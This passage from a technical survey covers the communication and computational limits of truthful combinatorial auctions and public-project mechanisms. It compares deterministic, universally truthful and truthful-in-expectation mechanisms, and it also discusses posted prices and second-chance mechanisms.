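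Suppose that two different menus, M and M′, led to the same transcript. The transcript would then stay the same if the bidder's values equalled M but the others' valuations produced M′, or the other way round. But some bundle S has different prices on the two menus. If S costs more on M, a bidder whose values equal M can buy S from M′ for less than it is worth to them. A truthful auction must leave this bidder with a profit, so the last bit would be 1 instead of 0. Each menu therefore has its own transcript, so an auction that uses c bits plus the extra one has at most 2^(c+1) menus.

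This proof requires bidders whose values can match any menu, so it does not apply to gross-substitutes bidders. Under VCG with two bidders, the price of a bundle S is what the other bidder loses without S, so each valuation of the other bidder produces a different menu. The number of gross-substitutes valuations is doubly exponential in m, so the taxation complexity is exponential, although the auction needs only polynomial communication.

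Dobzinski's results give two ways to prove limits on truthful auctions. For two bidders with rich enough valuations, such as XOS, he converts any truthful auction into a one-round protocol, in which each bidder sends one message at the same time and the auctioneer then allocates the items. The protocol has the same approximation ratio as the auction, and its messages are only polynomially longer. For any number of bidders with general valuations, the others can work out one bidder's whole menu with only polynomially more communication than the auction uses, so if finding the menu takes exponential communication, the auction does too.

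### Gaps for two and three bidders

Assadi and colleagues used the conversion to one round to prove the first gap. Two honest XOS bidders can achieve a ratio of 4/3 with polynomial communication. No deterministic one-round protocol with polynomial communication can beat 240/179, or about 1.341, so no deterministic truthful auction with polynomial communication can either. The gap is small, since honest bidders can get 75% of the best welfare and these truthful auctions can guarantee at most 74.6%.

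This gap disappears with a third bidder. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) gives the ratio for n honest XOS bidders as 1/(1 − (1 − 1/n)^n). This is 4/3 for two bidders but 27/19, or about 1.42, for three, which is worse than the two-bidder bound of 1.341. A better bound for two bidders would not restore the gap, because a one-round protocol achieves 32/23, or about 1.39, for two XOS bidders, which is still below 1.42.

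Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024) therefore studied the menus directly in *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*. They allowed each bidder to be either subadditive or single-minded. The table compares the ratios for honest bidders with the limits for deterministic truthful auctions, all with polynomial communication.

| Bidders | Honesty assumed | Limit for truthful auctions |
|---|---|---|
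| Two, XOS | 1.333 | 1.341 |
| Two, each XOS or single-minded | 1.333 | 1.618 |
| Three, each subadditive or single-minded | 2 | 1 + √3, or about 2.732 |

The number 1 + √3 comes from a dilemma about a single price. Alice wants only the set S, while Bob and Charlie have subadditive valuations and can achieve a welfare of c between them. Bob's and Charlie's valuations determine Alice's price p for S.

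If Alice values S at slightly more than p, she buys it. But Bob and Charlie may need the items in S and get almost no value from the rest. The welfare is then about p, although a welfare of c was possible.

If Alice values S at slightly less than p, she does not buy it. But Bob and Charlie may not need S, in which case the best welfare is about c + p. With polynomial communication, the auction can't guarantee more than c/2 from Bob and Charlie, because finding a better allocation for two subadditive bidders takes exponential communication.

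The ratio is therefore at least the larger of c/p and 2(c + p)/c. A higher price lowers the first and raises the second. They are equal when p is about 0.366c, and the ratio is then 1 + √3.

This argument has a gap, because knowing which set Alice wants might help the auction find a good allocation for Bob and Charlie. Ron and colleagues close the gap with a more elaborate family of valuations. For these valuations, an auction with a better ratio would need menus that take exponential communication to find.

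The result also holds when the number of bidders is proportional to log m. An algorithm for honest bidders can try every group of single-minded winners and divide the remaining items among the subadditive bidders, which preserves the ratio of 2. With polynomially many bidders, there are too many groups to try.

Qiu and colleagues proved that the best ratio for honest bidders then rises to 3. An algorithm achieves this ratio by finding the best allocation for the single-minded bidders alone and a 2-approximation for the subadditive bidders alone, then picking the better of the two. If the best allocation gives the two groups welfare x and y, the algorithm gets at least the larger of x and y/2, which is never less than (x + y)/3.

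The proof that no algorithm with polynomial communication does better uses items arranged in columns. Each single-minded bidder wants one whole column, and together these bidders can contribute a welfare of 1. The subadditive bidders can contribute 2 using only a small set of columns, which is hidden in their valuations. The best welfare is close to 3, since the hidden columns take little away from the single-minded bidders. But such an algorithm cannot find the hidden columns, and it gets at most about half of the subadditive bidders' welfare even if it gives them every column, so its total welfare is only about 1.

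Since 3 is greater than 1 + √3, the three-bidder limit no longer shows that truthfulness causes any loss. Truthful auctions may still do much worse than 3 with many bidders, but proving this would require a stronger limit.

### Strategies that react to earlier messages

All these gaps concern ex-post equilibrium, the weaker of the two standards of truthfulness for auctions with several rounds. The stronger standard, dominant-strategy truthfulness, also requires honesty to be best when other bidders behave in ways inconsistent with any valuation.

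Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022), in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, illustrate the difference between dominant strategies and ex-post equilibria with a second-price auction in which bidders announce their bids one after another. Suppose bidder 1 values the item at 10, and bidder 2 plans to bid 9 if bidder 1 bids 10, and 0 otherwise. If bidder 1 bids honestly, they win, pay 9 and gain 1. If they bid 11, they pay nothing and gain 10. Honesty is therefore not a dominant strategy. It is still an ex-post equilibrium, because an honest bidder 2 bids the same amount whatever bidder 1 bids. If both submit their bids at once, bidder 2 cannot react to bidder 1's bid, and the two standards coincide.

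Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2020), in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, proved that dominant-strategy truthfulness can require exponentially more communication than ex-post truthfulness for the same outcomes. They also showed that ex-post truthfulness can require exponentially more communication than finding the outcome when bidders are assumed to be honest, because the mechanism must also compute payments. In their example, Bob holds n secret bits and Alice's valuation identifies one of them. Finding the outcome takes only about log n bits of communication. But the prices that keep Alice honest must differ by about 2^i between outcomes i and i + 1 if Bob's bit i is 1, and hardly at all if it is 0. These differences add up across the outcomes, so the prices encode Bob's whole string, and computing them takes about n bits of communication.

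These examples use artificial valuations, but Dobzinski and colleagues found the same conflict in familiar auctions. For two bidders with gross-substitutes valuations, every dominant-strategy auction that always finds the best allocation needs exponential communication, while VCG needs polynomial communication in ex-post equilibrium. For general valuations and many bidders, dominant-strategy auctions need exponential communication even to guarantee an approximation ratio of m^(1−ε). These limits and those that follow apply to deterministic auctions.

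How much more communication dominant strategies need than an ex-post equilibrium depends on the number of bidders and on their valuations. With two bidders and rich enough valuations, the increase is only polynomial. Dobzinski and colleagues showed that with three bidders it can be exponential. When identical items are sold to bidders with diminishing returns, finding the exact optimum takes far more communication in dominant strategies than in ex-post equilibrium, but a dominant-strategy auction can come within 1% of the optimum with little communication.

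Qiu proved in October 2026 that no such cheap approximation exists for gross substitutes. He considered auctions that use at most 2^γ bits, never pay bidders and never charge honest bidders more than their value. Up to constant factors, the ratio is at least

- m/γ for general valuations,
- (m/γ)^(1/5) for XOS valuations,
- (m/γ)^(1/7) for gross-substitutes valuations.

Polynomial communication corresponds to a γ proportional to log m. The bound for general valuations is tight because Qiu and Weinberg's one-round auction matches it. For gross substitutes, VCG achieves a ratio of 1 in ex-post equilibrium, so the loss comes entirely from the stronger standard. The constants in the proof are so large that it excludes even a ratio of 2 for gross substitutes only when there are more than 10^22 items.

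### From a good auction to a one-round protocol

Qiu's proof extends a method from Dobzinski and colleagues and begins with a problem that is hard to solve in one round. The bidders form groups of η members, and each group has a special set of items that only one member values highly. The auctioneer knows the special sets but not who values them. Each bidder has a list of λ sets, where λ is exponentially large, and knows which of them they value but not which one is special. Unless the bidders send at least λ/η² bits, the auctioneer can hardly do better than guess which member of each group values its special set.

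Qiu then shows that a good dominant-strategy auction would solve this problem with its first informative round. The version for XOS and gross-substitutes valuations adds one item that every bidder values highly.

If Alice is the first bidder whose message depends on her valuation, every other bidder must reveal something about their value for the extra item in the same round. If Bob sent the same message whether he valued it a little or enormously, he could wait for Alice's message, then act as a weak competitor after one message and as a strong one after another. Alice might then gain by sending the wrong message, just as bidder 1 gained by bidding 11.

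The others can use the same trick against Bob. If his value for the extra item rises in tiny steps, his first message must change at some step. The others could treat him badly after the message he sends just below that step and normally after the one he sends just above it. His valuation is almost the same in both cases, so he would gain by exaggerating slightly unless the auction protected him from bad treatment. So once Bob has sent his first message, a dominant-strategy auction must guarantee him almost the profit he could get by exaggerating when the others play normally.

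Bob could still gain little from that guarantee if he has to pay nearly his full value. Qiu therefore doubles a few randomly chosen values on every list. A short first message rarely rules out that the special set's value was doubled. A bidder with the doubled value could imitate one without it, pay at most the original value and keep about that much as profit. The auction must guarantee roughly this profit to anyone whose first message fits the doubled valuation.

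In the resulting one-round protocol, each bidder sends only their first message. For each bidder, the auctioneer picks the valuation that fits the message and has the largest guaranteed value. The auctioneer simulates the auction with these valuations and gives each group's special set to a random member, chosen with probability proportional to the value that member obtained in the simulation. The member who really values the set usually has a large guarantee, and there are too few items for many others to obtain as much. The protocol therefore achieves a good ratio, which is impossible unless the original auction used very long messages.

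### Two submodular bidders

Qiu's proof for many bidders does not cover auctions with two bidders. In that case, selling all the items as one lot in a second-price auction gives a ratio of 2. Before his paper, nobody had found a truthful auction with polynomial communication that beat 2 for two submodular bidders, even with randomisation. Qiu's auction achieves (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618, on average over its coin tosses. Bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy even for bidders who know the results of the tosses.

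The auction first gives some items to the two bidders at random. Both bidders then state how much each remaining item would add, on its own, to what they already have. For each item, the bidder who states the higher amount gets the right to buy it at the other's amount, and both choose their favourite bundle from the items they may buy. This works well if the values of separate items nearly add up to the value of the bundle. If the values overlap heavily, the bidders may leave many items unsold, but in that case allocating items at random achieves more than half of the best possible welfare.

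Qiu proved that with two bidders, getting within a factor of 1.0001 of the optimum requires exponential communication for some gross-substitutes valuations, even if the auction randomises over dominant-strategy auctions. According to his paper, the AI model GPT 5.6 Pro largely generated the proof, building on a related result for one-round protocols.

### The unproved gap for many bidders

The original question remains open for ex-post truthfulness. With many submodular bidders and polynomial communication, the best deterministic truthful auction might have a constant approximation ratio or one close to √m. Nobody has proved that such an auction must do worse than an algorithm for honest bidders. Even with two submodular bidders, it is unknown whether a deterministic truthful auction can achieve a ratio better than 2.

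Some researchers conjecture that maximal-in-range auctions are optimal, which would make the gap roughly √m. Qiu and Weinberg note that no deterministic truthful auction with polynomial communication has had a better ratio than the best maximal-in-range auction known at the time. But randomised auctions with posted prices do far better, so a proof of the conjecture would have to depend on the auction being deterministic.

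Reducing to one-round protocols cannot establish a gap of √m for subadditive bidders, even for dominant strategies, because one-round protocols achieve m^(1/3). Dobzinski's theorems about menus do not have this limitation. To use them, one would have to show that every truthful auction with a good ratio has too many possible menus, or menus that take too much communication to find. Ron and colleagues showed this for three bidders, but only for a constant ratio, and their proof uses a single-minded bidder.

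## Randomised mechanisms

The 2008 theorems cover only deterministic mechanisms, so a planner might hope to avoid them by using randomisation. How far this works depends on whether truthful reporting must be each participant's best strategy for every random outcome or only on average.

### Honest whatever the coins show, or honest on average

A randomised mechanism is universally truthful if honesty is a best strategy for every result of its coin tosses. The planner in effect picks a deterministic truthful mechanism at random and runs it, so even an agent who knows the results in advance has no reason to lie.

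A mechanism is truthful in expectation if honesty maximises each agent's expected utility over the coin tosses, whatever the others report:

E[vᵢ(A(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[vᵢ(A(vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ)].

Every universally truthful mechanism has this property, but the converse is false, as a lottery shows. In the transmitter example, agent 1 values a at 4, b at 3 and {b, c} at 6. Suppose agent 1 is the only agent, and the planner charges nothing and considers only two options. The first is to build a. The second is to toss a coin and build {b, c} on heads or only b on tails, so its expected value to agent 1 is 4.5. The planner picks the option with the higher expected value according to agent 1's report.

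Honesty by agent 1 leads to the coin toss, which is better for it on average. But if agent 1 knew the coin would land on tails, it would do better to claim that c covers nothing, because the planner would then build a, which is worth 4 instead of 3.

A cautious agent might also prefer a certain 4 to an even chance of 6 or 3, and so have a reason to lie even without knowing how the coin will land. Dobzinski warns in *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* that truthfulness in expectation is suitable only for agents known to be risk-neutral. Universal truthfulness doesn't depend on agents' attitudes to risk.

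### Optimising over lotteries

VCG extends to lotteries. The planner fixes a set of lotteries over outcomes before seeing any reports, then chooses the one with the highest expected reported welfare and draws the outcome from it. Dughmi credits these maximal-in-distributional-range mechanisms to *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2009), which he wrote with Dobzinski. They are truthful in expectation with VCG payments, and the proof is the same as for VCG, with expected values in place of values.

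The planner must still find the best lottery in the range exactly. This can be easier than finding the best set, because probabilities can change gradually. If expected welfare is a concave function of the probabilities, any local maximum is also a global maximum, so the planner can improve the lottery step by step without getting stuck below the best one.

Dughmi found a suitable range for the flexible rule, under which the planner may choose fewer than k resources. The planner gives each resource j a number xⱼ between 0 and 1, where the numbers sum to at most k, and then makes k independent draws. Each draw picks resource j with probability xⱼ/k and picks nothing with the remaining probability. The planner builds every resource drawn at least once.

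Suppose the agents have coverage valuations. For each element, let y be the sum of xⱼ over the resources that cover it. A single draw misses the element with probability 1 − y/k, so the draws cover it with probability

1 − (1 − y/k)^k.

This is concave in y, and y is a sum of the xⱼ. Expected welfare is the sum of such terms over all elements and agents, so it is concave too, and standard convex optimisation methods can maximise it in polynomial time.

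The best lottery in the range has an expected welfare of at least 1 − 1/e times the optimum. Let O be an optimal set, and let xⱼ be 1 for its members and 0 for all other resources. The draws then include each member of O with probability 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k, which is more than 1 − 1/e. By submodularity, the expected welfare is at least that fraction of O's welfare. This lottery is in the range, so the planner's choice is at least as good.

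With agent 1 alone and k = 2, the best set is {b, c}, worth 6. Drawing twice from b and c selects both transmitters half the time and is worth 4.5 on average, exactly the guaranteed 75% of 6. The best lottery in the range gives all three transmitters the same probability and is worth about 4.67.

### Which valuations make the objective concave

The method works for matroid rank sums, a class that includes coverage valuations. A matroid is a family of sets, called independent, in which every subset of an independent set is also independent, and any independent set can be enlarged with some element of any larger one. The rank of a set S is the size of the largest independent set inside S. A matroid rank sum is a sum of matroid rank functions with non-negative weights. In a coverage valuation, each element to be covered contributes a rank of 1 if S includes a resource that covers it, and 0 otherwise.

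For k ≥ 2, Dughmi shows that the curvature of the expected value is a weighted average, over random sets S, of tables with the entries

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

Submodularity makes every entry zero or negative. The expected value therefore curves downwards when the planner raises several of the xⱼ together, but it may not when the planner raises some and lowers others. For matroid rank sums, the expected value curves downwards in every direction.

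Capped values can violate this condition. Suppose k = 2 and an agent values three resources at 1 each and a fourth at 2, with its total value capped at 2. Setting xⱼ to 2/3 for each of the first three resources gives an expected value of 1.67, and setting it to 1 for the fourth alone gives 1.5. The midpoint of these two settings gives 1.54, which is less than the average of the two expected values, 1.58.

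The planner also needs exact expected values, so Dughmi assumes that agents can answer a stronger kind of value query, which asks for the expected value of a set made up of some fixed resources and several random draws. For coverage valuations written out in full, the planner can calculate the answers with the formula above. For other valuations, the planner could estimate the answers from many ordinary value queries, but Dughmi could not keep the mechanism exactly truthful when the estimates had even small sampling errors.

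The best xⱼ may also be irrational. The planner therefore makes the random draws first and computes the xⱼ only as precisely as needed to tell which resources the draws select. High precision is rarely necessary, so the expected running time is polynomial.

The general method, convex rounding, comes from work on auctions. *Optimal Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions and Combinatorial Public Projects via Convex Rounding* (Dughmi, Roughgarden and Yan, 2014) applies it to both problems. Many approximation algorithms first find the best fractional solution and then round it at random to an actual outcome. That solution may not give the highest expected welfare after rounding, so agents may gain by misreporting. Convex rounding instead chooses the fractional solution that maximises expected welfare after rounding.

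In the auction version, xᵢⱼ is bidder i's fraction of item j, and the bidder receives the item with probability 1 − e^(−xᵢⱼ), so some items stay unsold. The auction also achieves a ratio of e/(e−1). Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do better for coverage valuations, even with honest bidders. Public projects need a different lottery because choosing each resource independently could exceed the limit of k. The 2014 paper extends both results to all non-negative weighted sums of gross-substitutes valuations.

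### Why the planner must sometimes leave a place empty

In the transmitter example, Dughmi's mechanism has a one-in-three chance of drawing the same transmitter twice, in which case it builds only one. Building a second transmitter would never reduce anyone's value, but it could make lying profitable.

Suppose the planner fills an empty place with b, or with c if b is already there. If agent 1 is honest, the draws are uniform and the filled sets are worth 5.44 on average. If agent 1 claims that a covers nothing, the planner draws only from b and c and, after filling any empty place, always builds {b, c}, worth 6. The lie raises agent 1's average value by 0.56, and a lone agent pays nothing under VCG.

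The planner could avoid this by optimising over the filled lotteries, but the objective might then no longer be concave. For coverage valuations, the difficulty is unavoidable when the planner must choose exactly k resources. *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions* proves that no polynomial-time mechanism that is truthful in expectation achieves a constant ratio in this setting, unless NP is contained in P/poly.

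### Dobzinski's two theorems on public projects

Dobzinski proved two further limits for submodular valuations and value queries. To achieve a ratio of m^(1/2−ε), a mechanism needs exponentially many queries if

- it is universally truthful, even under the flexible rule, or
- it is truthful in expectation and must choose exactly k resources.

The proof for universally truthful mechanisms adapts the direct-hardness method for auctions to a single agent with non-zero values. Any deterministic mechanism with a good approximation ratio must again offer this agent an exponentially large menu.

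Suppose a universally truthful mechanism has a ratio of r. On random inputs, at least one of the deterministic mechanisms it mixes must achieve about 1/r of the best welfare on average without using too many queries. That mechanism therefore achieves roughly 1/(2r) of the best welfare or more on at least 1/(2r) of the inputs. A small menu would do this on only an exponentially small fraction of the inputs, so the menu must still be huge.

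The theorem about truthfulness in expectation also needs only one agent. Let T be a target set of √m resources. If the agent values a set by how many members of T it contains, the mechanism must choose a lottery that includes at least m^ε members of T on average. Since no set contains more than √m of them, this lottery must include at least m^ε/2 with probability at least 1/(2√m). Its price can be at most √m above the price of the cheapest lottery on the menu, because otherwise the agent would prefer the cheapest one.

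Now suppose the agent has another valuation, defined using a very large number t. A set of fewer than k resources is worth t per resource, and a set of more than k is worth kt. A set of exactly k is worth kt if it includes at least m^ε/2 members of T, and (k − ½)t otherwise.

Since the planner must choose exactly k resources, a lottery can be worth more than (k − ½)t only if it has some chance of including enough of T. The lottery for the original valuation has a noticeable chance of this, and its price is negligible compared with t. A truthful mechanism must therefore choose a lottery with a similar chance. But if T is random, each value query has an exponentially small chance of finding a set that includes enough of T. Queries that don't find one give the same answers whatever T is, so they don't help the mechanism find such a set.

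This argument fails under the flexible rule. In Dughmi's range, drawing k times from T yields only about 0.63k different resources, worth about 0.63kt under the second valuation. Drawing k times from all m resources yields few repeats and is worth nearly kt, so the agent prefers it. The planner can choose this lottery without knowing anything about T.

Dughmi's mechanism is compatible with both theorems because it may choose fewer than k resources, is truthful only in expectation, and covers only some submodular valuations. The theorems don't limit communication, because a single agent could name its favourite set or lottery.

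### A polynomial limit for submodular valuations

Dobzinski left open whether truthfulness in expectation allows a good ratio for all submodular valuations under the flexible rule. Dughmi and Vondrák showed that, for some constant γ > 0, no mechanism that is truthful in expectation and uses polynomially many value queries achieves a ratio better than m^γ. This holds for public projects under the flexible rule, even with one agent, and for combinatorial auctions. It still holds if an agent who tells the truth may lose up to a small constant fraction of the best expected utility.

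The proof begins with an example in which mixing two good lotteries produces a worse one. The resources form two equal halves. Let x be twice the fraction chosen from one half, capped at 1, and let y be the same for the other. The agent's value is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y).

Given fractions of 1 in one half of the resources and 0 in the other, the rounding method for auctions includes each resource in the first half with probability 63% and none from the second. When there are many resources, the value is then almost certainly 1. If every fraction is ½, the method includes each resource with probability 39%, and the value is only about 0.955. Dughmi and Vondrák adjust the valuation slightly so that the planner cannot identify the halves with polynomially many value queries. The planner then has to treat all resources alike and loses about 4.5% of the value.

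To turn this into a polynomial loss, the proof repeats the construction on ever larger sets. If the mechanism has a good approximation ratio, then for any small target set, its range must contain a lottery that includes a reasonable share of that set. The target is then hidden as one half of a set twice its size. The planner can't identify the target, so the best lottery for the larger set must spread its choices over both halves and still be worth as much as the lottery aimed at the target. To do so, it must choose more resources, by a suitable measure. The larger set then becomes the hidden half in the next round. By the time the set contains all m resources, the lottery would have to choose more than k of them.

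For auctions, Dughmi and Vondrák apply the same construction to one bidder's menu and scale the bidder's values to deal with prices. Their theorem doesn't cover auctioneers who can ask for the exact expected value of a lottery. But if a mechanism used such questions to beat the limit, it could not stay even approximately truthful when the answers contained small errors. Otherwise, the auctioneer could estimate the answers from ordinary value queries, which the theorem does cover.

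### Posted prices

Demand queries allow much better randomised auctions, based on posted prices. The seller sets a price for each item, and the bidders then take turns buying their favourite bundle from what is left. Each purchase takes one demand query. A bidder's report affects neither the prices they face nor the items left when their turn comes, so reporting honestly is a best strategy. If the seller chooses the prices at random, the auction is universally truthful.

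For XOS bidders, there are always item prices that guarantee at least half of the best welfare. In a best allocation, each bidder values their bundle at the highest total that any of their price lists gives it. Let wⱼ be the value of item j on that list, and suppose the seller charges wⱼ/2 for each item. The seller earns wⱼ/2 from each item that sells. Any unsold items in a bidder's best-allocation bundle were available on that bidder's turn. The bidder could have bought them all for half of their listed value, so the bidder's utility is at least the sum of wⱼ/2 over these items. Welfare equals revenue plus the bidders' utilities, so it is at least the sum of wⱼ/2 over all items, which is half of the best welfare.

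The seller doesn't know wⱼ and can't find it by asking the bidders, who will pay the prices. *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders* (Assadi and Singla, 2019) describes how earlier auctions estimated a range for the prices and then guessed within it. The √log m ratio comes from *Breaking the Logarithmic Barrier for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders* (Dobzinski, 2016). The table shows how the ratio for XOS bidders has improved. Its last column gives each formula's value for a million items, with logarithms to base 2 and constant factors left out.

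| Year | Ratio | With a million items |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | log² m | 397 |
| 2007 | log m · log log m | 86 |
| 2012 | log m | 20 |
| 2016 | √log m | 4.5 |
| 2019 | (log log m)³ | 80 |
| 2020 | (log log m)² | 19 |
| 2026 | log log m | 4.3 |

The figures rise again in 2019 because these improvements are asymptotic. If all the constants were 1, (log log m)² would fall below √log m only once there were more than 2^65,536 items, while log log m would fall below it once there were more than 65,536.

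In *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions*, Assadi, Kesselheim and Singla (2020) find the prices by binary search. About log m candidate prices per item are enough, each twice the one before. The seller randomly divides the bidders into groups and runs one sale with each group, offering all the items every time. Each item starts at the middle candidate price. If the item sells, the seller discards the lower candidates; if not, the higher ones. After about log log m rounds, one price is left for each item, and the seller uses these prices in a final sale.

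A random choice made in advance decides which of these sales counts, and the others are only practice. Each bidder takes part in only one sale, so none can influence the prices they face. A suitable price for an item may come up in only one of the rounds, and the bidder who should get the item may be in another group. Each of these problems worsens the approximation ratio by a factor of about log log m. For subadditive bidders, even the best known prices add another such factor, making the ratio (log log m)³.

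### Prices at which items sell half the time

*Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, October 2026) removed one factor of log log m for XOS bidders. It builds on median prices, at which each item sells with probability one half.

To see why these prices are useful, suppose an item contributes w to the best welfare, has a price of p ≤ w and sells with probability q. By the same reasoning as for prices of wⱼ/2, the auction gets at least

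(1 − q)(w − p) + qp

in welfare from this item. If q = ½, this is w/2 whatever p is. The seller therefore doesn't need to know w, only whether the item sells too often or too rarely.

Exact median prices are hard to find because the price of one item affects demand for the others. These prices correspond to a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each item's price rises when the item sells too often and falls when it sells too rarely. Rubinstein and Singla look for something weaker, similar to a correlated equilibrium, in which prices can be random and depend on one another, and items need to sell about half the time only in a limited sense.

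By the formula, raising q slightly changes welfare by 2p − w per unit. Selling too often therefore lowers welfare only when the price is below w/2, and selling too rarely lowers it only when the price is above w/2. So the seller has to rule out only one pattern, in which an item sells too often at low prices and too rarely at high ones.

To detect this pattern, the seller considers every way to divide the price levels into low and high, and checks whether raising the low prices by one level and lowering the high ones would have helped. There are about log m price levels, and so about log m such adjustments. A standard learning algorithm needs a number of rounds proportional only to the logarithm of the number of adjustments, or log log m. The simpler method, which requires a sale probability near one half at every price level, would take about log m rounds.

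The seller trains the algorithm on successive groups of randomly ordered bidders, who receive nothing. In each round, the seller simulates sales to one group to find the prices at which each item would sell. The seller then picks the prices from a random round and offers them to a fresh group. Unlike in the binary search, the prices are good on average over the rounds, so picking a round at random loses only a constant factor. The remaining loss of log log m arises because only one group can buy. To guard against a single bidder holding most of the value, the auction sometimes sells all the items as one lot.

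### How much of the gap randomness removes

The table compares the best ratios, leaving out factors of m^ε and, in the entries that grow with m, constant factors. "At most" marks ratios that a known mechanism achieves but that may not be optimal.

| Setting | Honesty assumed | Deterministic and truthful | Universally truthful | Truthful in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly k resources, submodular, value queries | 1.58 | √m | √m | √m |
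| At most k resources, submodular, value queries | 1.58 | √m | √m | between m^γ and √m |
| At most k resources, coverage, written out in full | 1.58 | at most √m | at most √m | 1.58 |
| Auction, submodular, value queries | 1.58 | √m | √m | between m^γ and √m |
| Auction, coverage, written out in full | 1.58 | at most √m | at most √m | 1.58 |
| Auction, XOS, demand queries | 1.58 | at most √m | at most log log m | at most log log m |

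With value queries and submodular valuations, universally truthful mechanisms gain essentially nothing from randomness. Mechanisms that are truthful in expectation might improve somewhat on √m in auctions and under the flexible rule, but the gap would still grow as a power of m.

For coverage valuations written out in full, lotteries eliminate the gap in auctions and under the flexible rule if agents are risk-neutral. Under the exact rule, no constant approximation ratio is possible unless NP is contained in P/poly.

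With demand queries, randomness reduces the best known approximation ratio for auctions from nearly √m to log log m, without any assumption about bidders' attitudes to risk. The same is true in the communication model, which allows demand queries. Nobody has proved that deterministic auctions must do worse than randomised ones, or that randomised auctions cannot achieve a constant ratio.

Posted prices can also help when computation is limited. For bidders with capped values, answering demand queries is NP-hard in general, but Assadi and Singla's auction needs only a special kind that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer. It achieves a ratio of (log log m)³ in polynomial time, compared with √m for the deterministic auctions described earlier. Public projects have not benefited in the same way. Posted-price auctions learn from some bidders and sell to others, and Dughmi sees no way to apply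 such sampling to public projects, where everyone shares the same outcome.

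## Weaker demands than truthfulness

The √m barrier holds even for a public project with a single agent with a coverage valuation, although the agent and the planner want the same thing. Buchfuhrer attributes this to an asymmetry in the standard definitions, which limit the planner's computing power but not the agents'.

### Lies that nobody can find

The objection has four premises about a planner who charges nothing and runs the greedy algorithm for a single agent with a coverage valuation.

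1. The mechanism must run in polynomial time.
2. The mechanism is untruthful if a profitable lie exists, whether or not the agent could find it in polynomial time.
3. A lie is profitable only if it leads the algorithm to a set that the agent values more than greedy's honest choice.
4. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a set that beats greedy's guarantee of 63%.

If agents face the same computational limits as the planner, they will sometimes be unable to find the profitable lies that keep the greedy algorithm from being truthful. The planner might then be able to use the algorithm safely and keep its approximation guarantee.

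The fourth premise concerns only the worst case, which weakens the argument. In the transmitter example, agent 1 can get {b, c} instead of {a, b} by claiming that a covers nothing, and comparing three pairs is enough to see that this lie benefits the agent. Nisan and Ronen (2011) likewise note in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* that when a mechanism relies on lies being hard to compute, the lies may still be easy to find in typical cases.

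Redefining truthfulness doesn't solve the problem either. One definition would count a mechanism as truthful if no polynomial-time algorithm could find a profitable lie. Greedy would still fail this test because, as Buchfuhrer points out, an algorithm could have a lie for one particular valuation built in. If lies only had to be hard to find in the worst case, a mechanism could pass even if agents could usually manipulate it. A test based on average difficulty would depend on the assumed distribution of valuations, and an agent might have an algorithm tailored to its own valuation.

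### Letting agents improve the outcome

Nisan and Ronen propose a second-chance mechanism, which lets agents use what they know about an algorithm's errors without misreporting their valuations. The planner publishes the algorithm and a time limit. Each agent reports a valuation and may attach an appeal, a program that reads everyone's reports and suggests a different input for the algorithm. The planner runs the algorithm on the original reports and on each suggested input, then picks the outcome with the highest welfare according to the original reports. With n agents, the planner compares at most n + 1 outcomes.

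Payments follow the VCG formula, so an agent can gain from lying only if the lie leads the algorithm, or another agent's appeal, to an outcome with higher welfare, measured by the agent's true valuation and the others' reports.

Agent 1 can report honestly and attach an appeal that reruns greedy as if a covered nothing. If agent 1 is alone, the honest report leads to {a, b} and the appeal to {b, c}. These are worth 5 and 6, so the planner builds {b, c}. If agent 2 also takes part and values any pair containing a at 2, the two sets have a welfare of 7 and 6, so the planner keeps {a, b}. If agent 1 had instead reported that a covered nothing in the second case, under VCG payments, greedy would have chosen {b, c} and agent 1 would have been worse off by 1.

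Nisan and Ronen ask for a "feasibly dominant" action, meaning that the agent knows of no situation in which another action would be better for it. This is a weaker demand than truthfulness in the usual sense, which the mechanism doesn't meet. They prove that an honest action of this kind exists if the agent can work out its lies within some time T, bases them only on the algorithm and not on other agents' appeals, and has a time limit that is a suitable multiple of T. The agent can then write its whole method of lying into the appeal, and the planner will use the agent's true valuation to compare the outcome of the honest report with every outcome that lying could have produced.

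If everyone is honest, the welfare is at least as high as the algorithm would achieve without appeals, so greedy's 63% guarantee still holds. But the planner must assume that agents have limited time to compute and know little about one another's appeals. An agent with more computing time may find a lie that no permitted appeal can reproduce, so Buchfuhrer objects that a similar asymmetry remains. Nisan and Ronen acknowledge that they found no natural limit on agents' computing power that would make honesty an equilibrium in the standard sense.

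### Using the agents' own computing power

In Buchfuhrer's alternative, the instance-oracle model, the planner can ask agents for the computations they would need to lie. For example, a k-demand query is a demand query that the agent must answer with exactly k resources. The answers depend on the agents' actual valuations, so they don't allow the planner to solve arbitrary NP-hard problems. An agent who values nothing, for instance, names the k cheapest resources.

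With one coverage agent, there is no barrier, because a single query with all prices at zero returns the best set. With two, there is a barrier for maximal-in-range mechanisms. Buchfuhrer proves this using vertex cover on graphs where every vertex has three edges, which is still NP-hard. The edges of such a graph can be coloured with four colours so that no two edges of the same colour meet. Agent 1 values a set of vertices by how many edges of the first two colours it covers, and agent 2 does the same for the other two.

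At most two of an agent's edges meet at any vertex, so each agent's part of the graph consists of separate paths and cycles. A polynomial-time algorithm can find the best vertices in such a graph at any prices, so the planner can answer every query itself and gains nothing by asking the agents. But social welfare is the number of edges covered in the whole graph, so maximising it solves the vertex cover problem.

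A square with both diagonals is a small example. If agent 1 cares about the four sides and agent 2 about the two diagonals, two corners are enough to cover each agent's lines separately, but covering all six lines takes three.

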